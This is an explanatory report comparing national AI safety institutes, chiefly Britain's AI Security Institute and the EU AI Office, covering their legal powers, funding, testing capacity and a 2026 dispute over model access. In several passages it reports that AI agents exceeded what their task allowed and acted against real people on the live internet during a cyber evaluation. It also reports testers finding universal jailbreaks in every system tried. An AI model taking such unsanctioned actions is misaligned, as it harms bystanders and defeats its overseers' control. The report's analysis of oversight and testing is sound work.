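# National AI Safety Institutes Compared: Mandates, Legal Powers and Capacity to Test AI Models

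## What a national AI safety institute is and how to compare one with another

An AI safety institute is a public or state-backed body set up to study and test the risks of advanced AI models. The United Kingdom and the United States launched the first two in November 2023, and about a dozen governments have now set one up or promised to. The institutes test models, develop testing methods, advise the rest of government on the results, and share methods and findings with similar bodies abroad. They focus mostly on frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model that counted as frontier in 2024 may be ordinary by 2026.

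A body's name does not reliably show whether it is a national AI safety institute. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (UK AISI for short) in February 2025. The American equivalent, a testing centre inside the standards agency NIST, began as the US AI Safety Institute and has also been renamed (US CAISI for short). The European Union gave the role to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act. Singapore designated an existing centre at Nanyang Technological University as its institute (Carnegie Endowment, 2024).

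Testing, regulating and setting standards are different jobs, though one body may do more than one of them. A tester finds out what a model can do and how it behaves. A regulator can order a company to do something and punish it for refusing. A standards body writes down agreed methods, so that two teams measuring the same model get comparable answers.

UK AISI is a tester. When it was founded, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) stated that the institute was not a regulator and would not be responsible for decisions to release a model. The institute has kept that position. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published under the name AI Security Institute, says it is not seeking to mandate requirements for developers, but wants to help establish practices that could later inform formal technical standards. A tester can therefore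 do some standards work without gaining any power over companies. US CAISI has been housed in a standards agency from the start, while the AI Office is a regulator that also evaluates models.

### What happens in a test

A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model before its release, while the developer can still fix it or hold it back. Much of the testing concerns misuse, and the most serious kinds are often grouped as CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or hazards). The fear is that a model could coach someone through steps they could not manage alone. Testers use the term "uplift" for how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. An institute that tests for some CBRN risks may not test for all four. UK AISI's first testing plan listed chemical and biological capabilities, along with cyber-attack, but did not mention radiological or nuclear ones.

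Safeguards testing checks whether a model's protections against misuse hold up. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and may add filters, and testers try to get past both. The results need to be read alongside tests of the model's dangerous knowledge, because a model with weak protections and little such knowledge is a smaller problem than a very knowledgeable one whose protections fail after a few hours' work.

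Suppose that a company is some weeks away from releasing a model, and that an institute without legal powers wants to know whether the model could help an amateur with dangerous biology. Under the procedure that Britain's AI Safety Institute (2024) published in February 2024, the work would go roughly like this:

1. Staff choose the model on an estimate of its risk, using the computing power that went into training it and how widely people will be able to use it. They ask the company for access, and the company agrees.
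2. They run automated question sets, which give a broad but shallow reading. On one such set of 101 microbiology questions, the accuracy of language models had risen from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023.
3. Where the scores look worrying, specialists "red-team" the model: they spend time with it, probe what it knows and try to break its safeguards.
4. For a firmer answer, researchers can run an uplift study, comparing what people achieve with the model against what they achieve with existing tools such as internet search.
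5. Staff send their findings to the company, without any warranty that the findings are accurate. The company decides whether to release.
6. The institute publishes a selected part of the results. It keeps its detailed methods secret so that nobody can game them, and it restricts proprietary and security-sensitive material.

No one declares the model safe at any point in the process. The institute described its evaluations as preliminary and incomplete, and as a secondary check on the developer's own. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) recounts that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was tested before its release in June 2024, and that the American institute also received the results.

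### From Bletchley to Seoul

The model for these institutes came from Britain. In April 2023 the government announced a £100 million taskforce on frontier AI. On 26 October the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that it would become a permanent institute, according to *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter from his technology secretary to a House of Lords committee (Donelan, 2023). A week later he hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

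On the summit's second day, a smaller group met to discuss testing. *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement published by the UK government, lists leaders from ten countries and the European Union, as well as Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. China took part in the summit but is not on that list. In its press release, the UK government described a plan to test models before and after deployment, with a role for governments, particularly where national security, safety or harm to society was at stake.

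The plan depended on companies' voluntary cooperation. Leading companies had pledged to give the taskforce priority access, but the founding paper records only that ministers would seek the same access for the institute that replaced it.

Japan set up its own institute in February 2024. On 21 May, at the next summit, in Seoul, the ten countries and the EU agreed to the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which committed them to a network of such institutes. The network has since changed its name. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), by the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the statement defined no specific goals or mechanisms for working together.

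Araujo, Fort and Guest surveyed the field that autumn for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They grouped the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave" and found that all three were technical government bodies with a clear safety mandate and no regulatory powers. But only the British institute had published substantial work on concrete evaluations. The Japanese institute planned to adopt tests from abroad and had announced that it would not do its own research and development.

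Araujo and colleagues thought the lack of powers was mostly an advantage because it kept the institutes small and expert, spared them the procedures that properly apply to an agency able to coerce people, and kept them out of political fights over an economically important industry. They also took the opposing arguments seriously. Regulators who work alongside testers might write technically sounder rules, and a tester that depends on friendly relations with companies may go easy on them or weaken support for real regulation. They also noted press reports that some companies had failed to cooperate with UK AISI, which the institute denied.

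The findings describe the situation in October 2024, so they can't establish what any particular body can do now. The concern about access remains, and it is the reason for asking about the law first.

### Four questions on binding force

Binding force means what the law lets a body require of developers, and what happens to a developer that refuses. Four questions bring it out:

1. Does a statute establish the body?
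2. Must developers give it information or access?
3. May it act on what it finds?
4. What penalty backs it?

A "yes" to one of these questions implies very little about the rest. A statute protects a body from ministers who lose interest, since they would need the legislature's help to abolish it, but the same statute may put no duty on any company. A duty to hand over information also differs from a duty to give access, because a developer can submit a safety document without letting anybody outside the company run the model. The power to act includes ordering a correction or restricting a release, and a body without it can only advise. A legal duty with no penalty behind it works much like a request, and one backed by a small fixed fine may work much the same way for a very large company.

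UK AISI is a directorate of a government department. It tests models under voluntary agreements, has no authority over their release and cannot impose penalties. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, can carry out inspections and impose fines.

A country may give the power to demand documents and levy fines to a ministry or another regulator rather than to its institute. The four questions therefore apply first to the institute and then to whichever authority enforces the country's AI rules. A fair comparison needs to keep the two sets of answers separate and include whether the enforcing authority can use the institute's test results.

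An institute without legal powers can still have influence. Araujo and colleagues argued that being part of government had probably helped these bodies negotiate access, because companies that refused risked stronger enforcement later. That is plausible, but events in September 2026 showed the limits of this leverage. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported that OpenAI let UK AISI test its GPT-6 Astra before release, while Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving the institute access. The following month, Britain's AI minister said the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. All of this is voluntary access, which the developer grants by agreement and can withhold without breaking a law.

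### Measuring the capacity to test

Evaluation capacity is the staff, money, computing power, test suites, secure facilities and model access that a body can use for testing. It is separate from legal power. Governments most readily publish headcounts, budgets and lists of finished tests, all of which can mislead.

The useful headcount for comparing institutes is the number of people who build or run tests on a given date, but few governments publish it. The AI Office had more than 125 staff in August 2026, according to the website veda.ng, a secondary source. They worked across six units, one of which was AI safety. UK AISI reported "two dozen researchers" in February 2024. Comparing these two figures sets a whole regulator, including its policy staff, against one research team two and a half years earlier.

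Budget comparisons go wrong more often, usually because they put a total for several years next to an annual figure. The comparison table in *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, by the think tank CFG, lists the British institute as having £100 million, secured until 2030. Spread over seven financial years, that would be about £14 million a year. But the institute's founding paper describes the £100 million as an *initial* investment in the taskforce. Ministers also promised to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 level of funding each year to the end of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money. CFG describes the funding correctly further down the same page, but Araujo and colleagues repeated the table's version in a table of their own.

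That second table lists Canada's C$50 million in the same column as the American institute's US$10 million, but Canada's money was for five years and the American money was for one. Spread evenly, Canada's allocation is C$10 million a year, which is less than the American sum.

A list of published tests can leave out much of an institute's testing. *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, an article in the business magazine Raconteur, counted two detailed evaluations of named models by UK AISI, although the institute had by then tested 22 models whose names it withheld. This gap is expected, because the institute said at the outset that it would publish only part of its results. A list can also make an institute's access to models look better than it is. Anyone can test a model that its developer has made available for download, so even a long list of reports on such models doesn't show whether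 companies give the institute access before release.

The remaining measures get less attention, partly because they are harder to put in a table. Britain promised its institute priority use of a national computing resource that was to include Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol. Test suites are easier to share than computers. UK AISI released its testing framework, Inspect, as open-source software, so a small institute can run serious tests with tools it did not build. This gives it some capacity, but it depends on others to keep the tools current.

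Secure facilities matter because the tests themselves can do harm. In August 2026 UK AISI reported that AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own using software tools) had exceeded what their task allowed and acted against real people during a cyber evaluation. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and tightened its controls on internet access. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that most evaluation activity could resume only around the start of October. During those weeks the institute could not run some of its most important tests, but its staff count and budget would have shown no change.

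Governments tend to announce institutes well before anyone works in them. No official text defines when such a body is "operational", so this report counts one as operational if it has named leadership, working staff and at least one published test or test method. Methods count because some institutes write guidance for other people's testing and because many results stay confidential. UK AISI would have met this definition by February 2024, with a chair, its two dozen researchers and a published account of how it tests. Canada would not have met it in October of that year, when it had allocated its C$50 million but had given no public update on the institute. The standard is deliberately low, so a body can meet it with a handful of staff and one methods paper, without ever having had access to an unreleased frontier model.

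## United Kingdom: the AI Security Institute and testing by consent

UK AISI depends on voluntary access to AI models and has no legal right to demand it, although Bloomberg, in a report republished by Business Standard, called the institute the world's best-funded government-backed AI body.

The AI Security Institute grew out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Sunak recalled that the pace of development had surprised even the company heads.

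### Mandate and place in government

The AI Security Institute says on its website that its mission is to equip governments with "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced ...". Its researchers follow AI development and evaluate risks to national security and public safety. They also work on remedies, including safeguards, alignment (getting a model to pursue the aims its developers intend) and control (limiting the damage if alignment fails).

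Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the institute on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute also gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on crimes such as using AI to make child sexual abuse images. The institute would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and would not look at bias or freedom of speech.

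Kyle said in the same release that the institute's work would not change, which seems about right for frontier testing. He still raised the worry about people losing control of AI, though the word "Security" might suggest that ministers had dropped it. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, and he listed that alongside cyber-attacks and chemical and biological weapons. The institute's letter to the prime minister in November 2026 was about the same worry.

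The institute was a directorate of DSIT until Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, broke up the department. The UK government's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* page lists three successors: the Cabinet Office, the culture department, and a new department for business, innovation, science and trade. The institute moved to the Cabinet Office, along with responsibility for AI strategy and the public sector's use of AI, according to the UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet*.

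The institute now belongs to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, a new organisation that also houses 10 Downing Street and core Cabinet Office functions. The UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* also places an AI Taskforce there, chaired by Lord Vallance and focused mainly on the government's AI strategy. The changes to other parts of DSIT's AI work were messier. Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition* reported that ministers had split governance of the £500 million Sovereign AI Fund between two departments.

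The move put the institute's directors closer to the prime minister. It also showed how easily the government can move a body that was not created by an Act of Parliament.

### Staff and money

In October 2026 the institute claimed "over 100 technical staff" on its website. It had reported two dozen researchers in February 2024, so the team has grown about fourfold if both counts use the same categories, which they may not. The newer figure may also be out of date, because the same web page still placed the institute in DSIT nearly three months after Burnham had announced the department's end. In its account of its origins, the institute calls itself the world's largest government team dedicated to AI safety and security research. This is plausible because the EU's AI Office has a similar or larger headcount, but many of its staff work on policy and enforcement.

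On 24 October 2026, four days before the Budget, the government announced an additional £120 million for the institute, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The article, from the news agency AFP, gives no period for the funding, and Burnham's office did not give one when it summarised the Budget on 30 November. The money would come to £40 million a year over three years or £24 million a year over five, so it can't be listed as an annual budget until the government gives a period.

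*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) mentions another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. This comes on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review, the government's multi-year budget round. Most of this money is probably not for the institute. The £120 million is probably part of the £500 million, since both belong to the October Budget, so adding the two may count the same money twice.

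The old department's annual report for 2025–26, published on 14 July, cannot settle the question because its accounts stop at 31 March 2026, almost seven months before the new money (DSIT, 2026). Spending after the move should appear in the Cabinet Office's accounts, so following the institute's budget from year to year will require both departments' accounts.

### What developers have agreed to

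The AI Security Institute has no statutory basis, and its powers are limited to giving advice and publishing. Developers have no duty to give it information or access and face no penalty for refusing.

In July 2025 an MP asked whether the technology secretary planned to give the institute statutory powers. In *AI Security Institute*, a written answer for the department, Clark (2025) replied that expert regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems "at the point of use". That October a member of the House of Lords asked whether the institute's advisory role would grow to include binding regulatory functions. In the government's written answer, also titled *AI Security Institute*, Lloyd (2025) described the institute's job as research into the most serious emerging risks and listed cyber and chemical-biological risks, criminal misuse and autonomous systems.

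Regulation at the point of use means a medical regulator handles AI in medicine, a financial regulator handles AI in banking, and so on. This works tolerably well for a product with one purpose, but a frontier model has many, and the dangers UK AISI tests for exist before any hospital or bank buys it. Clark's word "most" allowed for exceptions, but no British regulator is responsible for checking frontier models before release. The second set of answers, for whoever enforces the country's AI rules, is therefore nearly as empty as the institute's own.

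The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Burnham's office promoted on 30 November, would not require developers to give the institute access to their models. Its duties concern the defence of computer systems. The bill would toughen the rules for essential services such as energy and water, and extend them to data centres and companies that manage other firms' IT. Organisations covered by the bill would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours and would face larger fines for breaking the rules. In a letter that Parliament published in September 2026, the Commons science committee asked whether the government still thought voluntary commitments were sufficient or was considering additional statutory requirements.

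The institute relies on agreements rather than legal powers, and the public knows little about their terms. ITPro quoted a letter to a parliamentary committee in which the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote of "long-standing arrangements to test models from major AI developers". On its website, the institute tells job applicants that staff have "priority access to top models", and announces a memorandum of understanding on research with Google DeepMind. These descriptions don't cover how many days the testers get, whether they may try a version with its safeguards switched off, or who decides what the institute can publish. Each of these terms affects what a test can find. A team with three days and a fully protected model can learn something about the model's safeguards, but much less about what the model could do without them.

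Some agreements between the government and AI developers have little to do with testing. On the day the institute was renamed, ministers announced an agreement with Anthropic about how AI could help the economy grow.

Anthropic kept a new model from the AI Security Institute in September 2026 and, according to Bloomberg, did not tell the institute why. Either its testing arrangement with the institute did not cover every new model, or breaking it carried no consequence.

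Companies have reason to agree to testing, because the institute tells them where a model's safeguards failed in time for them to fix the problem. According to DSIT's December 2025 press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time the institute's testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. Nobody can say how much of that improvement came from the institute's feedback. The testers still got past the safeguards of every system they tried.

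### Cyber testing

The institute's testing capacity is easiest to see in cyber, where it has tested the same kind of skill for long enough to show a trend. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, released in December 2025, drew on two years of tests. Models succeeded on under 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 and around 50% in 2025. In 2025 a model also completed an expert-level task for the first time, one that calls for up to ten years of experience.

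Short tasks leave out much of what makes a real attack difficult. An intruder has to find a way in, steal passwords, move from machine to machine and keep going when something fails. The institute therefore also uses a simulated network attack of 32 steps. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's newest cyber-capable model, completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version completed it in 6 of 10 in May.

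A modest gain in a model's reliability at each step could double the number of attacks it completes. If all 32 steps were equally hard and a single failure ended the attempt, a model that got each step right 95% of the time would finish only about 19% of its attempts. It would need to get each step right about 96% of the time to finish 30%, and about 98% of the time to finish 60%. Real attacks are more forgiving, since an attacker can often try again.

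Did the newer version really double it? Ten attempts are too few to tell. By Wilson's method, a standard one for small samples, the 95% interval for 3 successes in 10 runs from about 11% to 60%. For 6 in 10 it runs from about 31% to 83%. Both results fit a true success rate of 45% quite comfortably. Another way to see it is to suppose that the two versions are equally good and that luck alone divided the nine successes between them. A split at least as uneven as three and six would then turn up about 37% of the time. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real difference between 30% and 60%, at the usual 5% threshold for significance, the testers would need a little over 40 attempts with each version.

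None of this weakens the April result by itself, since three completed attacks are enough to show that the model can complete the attack. But they don't show that it could break into a well-defended company, where an outsider would first have to get access. According to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*, the institute stressed that the tests took place under controlled conditions and that the model had explicit instructions and access to the system.

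The institute also found that the model did better with more computing power. A poorer institute could therefore run the same test on the same model, stop earlier because it had run out of money, and conclude that the model was less dangerous. Its result would be accurate for the computing power it had used but would understate what a rich attacker could do.

The findings reached people who could act on them. The same week, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, and the security minister, Dan Jarvis, signed an open letter telling company boards to treat cybersecurity as a "board-level priority". The institute can only advise, so its test results can achieve little more than this.

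The longer trend is stronger evidence than the comparison between two sets of ten attempts. In December 2025 the institute estimated that the length of some cyber tasks that AI could complete without human direction was doubling roughly every eight months. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reported that by February 2026, with newer models, the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and that the strongest models since then have improved faster still. Task length multiplies by about 2.8 in a year if it doubles every eight months, and by about 5.3 if it doubles every five. Still, the December estimate covered only some cyber tasks, and a few very strong new models can shift a short trend substantially.

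The institute has also tested "open-weight" models, which needs no developer's consent because anyone can download and run them. It found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the length of task that models can complete doubles about every five months, the newer gap amounts to roughly one doubling. So if a developer withholds a closed model from testing, the institute can expect to find similar cyber skills in a downloadable model within about half a year. But by then everyone else can download that model too, so testing it comes too late to serve the purpose of testing before release.

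A test in Inspect, the institute's open-source framework, consists of a set of tasks, a procedure for running the model on them, and a rule for scoring the result. Because these parts are separate, another team can run the same tasks on a different model without rebuilding the test. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute released an "Engineering Playbook", which made more of the software behind its evaluations public. Anyone can download Inspect without telling the institute, so there is no full list of Inspect's users.

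*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) confirms that agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in July 2026. The incident led the institute to pause its riskiest cyber evaluations. A test environment that contained last year's models may not contain this year's, so the institute has to keep strengthening it just to keep running its existing tests.

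### The access dispute of September and October 2026

The institute began to lose access to models before anyone outside government knew that the White House was involved. In June 2026 the United States temporarily restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which in effect barred foreign users from both. On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, for approved partners only, and UK AISI did not receive it. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations.

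British officials told the Financial Times that they feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. Anthropic had given a narrower account in its launch announcement, saying that the model was available only to a set of US organisations and that the company was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

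Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Burnham in the Commons about the withheld model, and the prime minister acknowledged "risks to national security" from AI, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business and Trade Committee, complained in a letter published by UK Parliament that the committee had asked to meet the institute in July and that the institute had not confirmed a meeting for almost two months. He said it had then proposed a date in the party conference recess, when MPs would be away. Byrne asked for a reply by 15 September.

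De Zoete wrote to Byrne that month, acknowledging that the institute had not had access to Mythos 5.1. He added that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model. He also told the committee that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. As Mint reported, he argued that the institute's relationships let it test a range of models representing "industry-wide capability jumps".

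That argument has some merit. If several companies reach a similar level at about the same time, the government can learn roughly what the others can do by thoroughly testing one company's model. But nobody can judge from that test how well another company's safeguards work, and Anthropic had deliberately relaxed the safeguards on Mythos 5.1.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September. A senior US official told Politico that the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. "They're American companies", the official said, and this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". A British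 official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

On 22 September, Burnham met Donald Trump in New York during a trip on which he presented Britain as an "honest broker" in AI and promoted the institute for a leading role in AI safety. Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme".

Press accounts differ on what the request was. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* called it a ban and gave it as the reason Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1. Politico said the Americans were to test models first, which fits the known facts better. If the policy covered every new frontier model, a ban would have stopped UK AISI from testing GPT-6 Astra, whereas OpenAI could have let the British test it after the Americans. The request may well also explain why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, since the request could predate Politico's report. Anthropic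 declined to comment to Politico, so the link remains an inference.

The order in which countries test a model can still have much the same effect as a ban. The period between finishing a model and releasing it is short. If American testers use most of it, the British institute gets the model too late for its findings to change anything before release.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision and American developers could again give the British government early access to their models (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, confirmed the reversal in a speech the next day. He had lobbied for the change, and he credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together.

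The Telegraph's report came 17 days after Politico's made the request public, but the institute had been without access for longer. Mythos 5.1 had been out for 40 days by 11 October, and Narayan's reported remarks did not make clear whether Anthropic would now give the institute access to it. He suggested that the new arrangement might not last, telling Bloomberg that "you have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" when you depend on someone else's technology, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

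The September dispute showed that a company's own government also has a say in whether the institute gets voluntary access to its models. UK AISI had kept up its relations with Anthropic throughout (de Zoete described the two as in daily conversation), and its technical reputation had not suffered, but this was not enough to get it the model. It took a minister's lobbying to restore access, and the current American administration or a later one could withdraw it again.

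### The letter of November 2026

Seven weeks later, Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned the world about AI, drawing on the institute's advice. Its two directors wrote to him on 29 November about the growing risks from AI. He had them publish the letter the next day, while he gave evidence to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) focused on "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement.

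According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the directors observed that AI companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models, and wrote that self-improvement without people had "come a lot closer in recent months". They also judged that today's safety techniques have significant limitations, with "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". Burnham read out the conclusion they drew from this, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The directors wrote that they "remain highly uncertain" about it.

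Of these claims, the one about safety techniques is the easiest to defend, because it is only that nobody has yet shown something. The conclusion is a forecast. The directors hedged it with "could" and admitted uncertainty, but in the passages that Burnham and the press quoted, they gave no probability or date. The institute's published measurements support the forecast only in part. The doubling times that ITPro reported alongside the letter come from cyber tasks, which, like AI research, require long stretches of unsupervised technical work, but a model can be very good at breaking into computers and still be unable to design its own successor.

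Others put less emphasis on the uncertainty when they repeated the warning. Burnham quoted it to the committee, but said in his own words that the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point", and ITPro's summary of the institute's view left out "highly uncertain". The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, had already voiced this worry in May, when she told The Star that what kept her up at night was how fast the technology moved compared with governments.

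The week before the warning, a cyber-attack that Burnham believed AI had assisted forced the work and pensions ministry to take services offline. He told MPs that there had been more AI-assisted cyber-attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. That count reflects how attackers use existing models and has little bearing on whether AI will soon improve itself.

Burnham then gave the institute a larger role. Before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, the institute is to publish details of new international standards for discussion. Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027, and Burnham wants to use the presidency to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. He offered the institute's expertise to other countries, and to AI companies that want an independent evaluation of their models. He also set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs, giving the institute's findings a more direct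 route to ministers.

Burnham asked developers to be transparent and invited them to work with the institute on the standards, but he announced no duty to do either. One of the four principles he wants the G20 to adopt is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks. In Britain, UK AISI still needs the developer's agreement to carry out that check on an unreleased model.

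## European Union: the AI Office and its power to inspect and fine

The European Commission can legally require companies to provide things that UK AISI can only request, including access to a model. On 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models, and companies that refuse to cooperate risk a fine. By early December, the office had sent two rounds of questions but had not announced any evaluations, orders or fines.

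### A regulator that also tests

The AI Office is part of DG CONNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy. The EU AI Act, formally *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), defines the office as a function of the Commission, so the office's powers are legally the Commission's. The Commission could rename the office or move it to another department, much as Burnham moved UK AISI, but the Commission would keep its duties under the Act until the European Parliament and the member states' governments changed the law.

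The AI Act lets the AI Office run its own evaluations of models as part of enforcing the law. Companies assess the risks of their own models and report the results, and a regulator that could only read those reports would struggle to tell whether they were right. Unlike UK AISI, the AI Office can use a finding as grounds for an order or as evidence in a case that ends in a fine. The drawback is that companies have more reason to bring lawyers to meetings with its testers.

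Besides enforcement, the office has the task of getting Europeans to use more AI. The European Commission's web page *European AI Office* lists units for robotics, innovation policy, health and AI "for societal good", as well as the safety unit and one for regulation and compliance.

The safety unit, which officials call A3, checks how companies assess and reduce the risks of the most advanced models, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian article that draws on reporting by Politico. The unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, so Lucilla Sioli, who leads the whole office, ran it. In December 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* that the Commission had chosen Delescluse. He has a doctorate in neuroscience and two decades of experience in digital policy,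 but had not worked on AI safety before. The post of lead scientific adviser stayed empty longer, until the Commission appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, around the time enforcement began.

The figure of more than 125 staff, which the office's web page also gives, is out of date. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* gave the same figure back when the safety unit had no head. In June 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told the European Parliament that the office employed more than 140 people. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on AI safety* reported that over 40 of them worked in the safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Press counts from late July put the unit at 36 or 37. UK AISI claims over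 100 technical staff, so on a like-for-like comparison the AI Office has less than half as many people who could run a test.

*EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by WTOP News, said the office was gaining "an additional 38 people" to monitor AI companies. That figure is so close to the size of the existing unit that it may describe the same people, so adding it to the total would be unwise.

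The AI Office's web page gives no budget and names no contractors. *Answer for question E-001868/25* (Virkkunen, 2025) refers the Parliament to an overview of costs in a Commission working document. The Commission buys testing help from outside contractors for CBRN and other risks, and it can appoint independent experts to carry out an official evaluation on its behalf. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also supports DG CONNECT. By June 2026 Anthropic had offered ENISA access to its Mythos model under a voluntary arrangement like those in Britain.

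### Which models face the strictest rules

The Act has two tiers of duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their own products. Every provider must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content it trained the model on. Providers of models "with systemic risk" must do more. The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at a given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact.

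How does a company know whether its model is one of these? Article 51 presumes that it is if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic steps of arithmetic a computer performs. Engineers estimate this total by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (the fragments of text it learns from), and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens comes out at

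6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24,

which is just under the line. With 20 trillion tokens the same model reaches 1.2 × 10^25 and falls under the stricter rules.

The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It may argue that its model nonetheless poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may accept or reject the argument. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on factors such as its performance and number of users. Training compute is a crude guide to danger, but a company can calculate it before the finished model exists to be tested.

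Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk have four further duties:

1. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming), and document what they did.
2. They must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level.
3. They must keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay.
4. They must protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

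None of these duties requires a company to get the Commission's approval before releasing a model. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) states that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but the Act contains no waiting period, so a company can launch a model while the AI Office is still deciding whether to evaluate it.

### From a question to a recall

The office may learn of a problem from its own monitoring, a company's incident report or a whistleblower. Article 90 adds a formal route through the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The panel can send the office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert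 must set out the facts and the panel's reasons, but it doesn't oblige the Commission to act.

Under Article 91, the Commission can ask a provider for the documents that the Act requires it to keep and for any further information needed to judge compliance. The Commission may discuss the request with the provider first. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

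Article 92 also lets the office evaluate the model itself, after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. The office can do this if the company's answers were not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the panel. The European Commission's *Article 92* web page describes access through an API, which lets outside software send a model prompts and receive its answers, or through other technical means, including source code.

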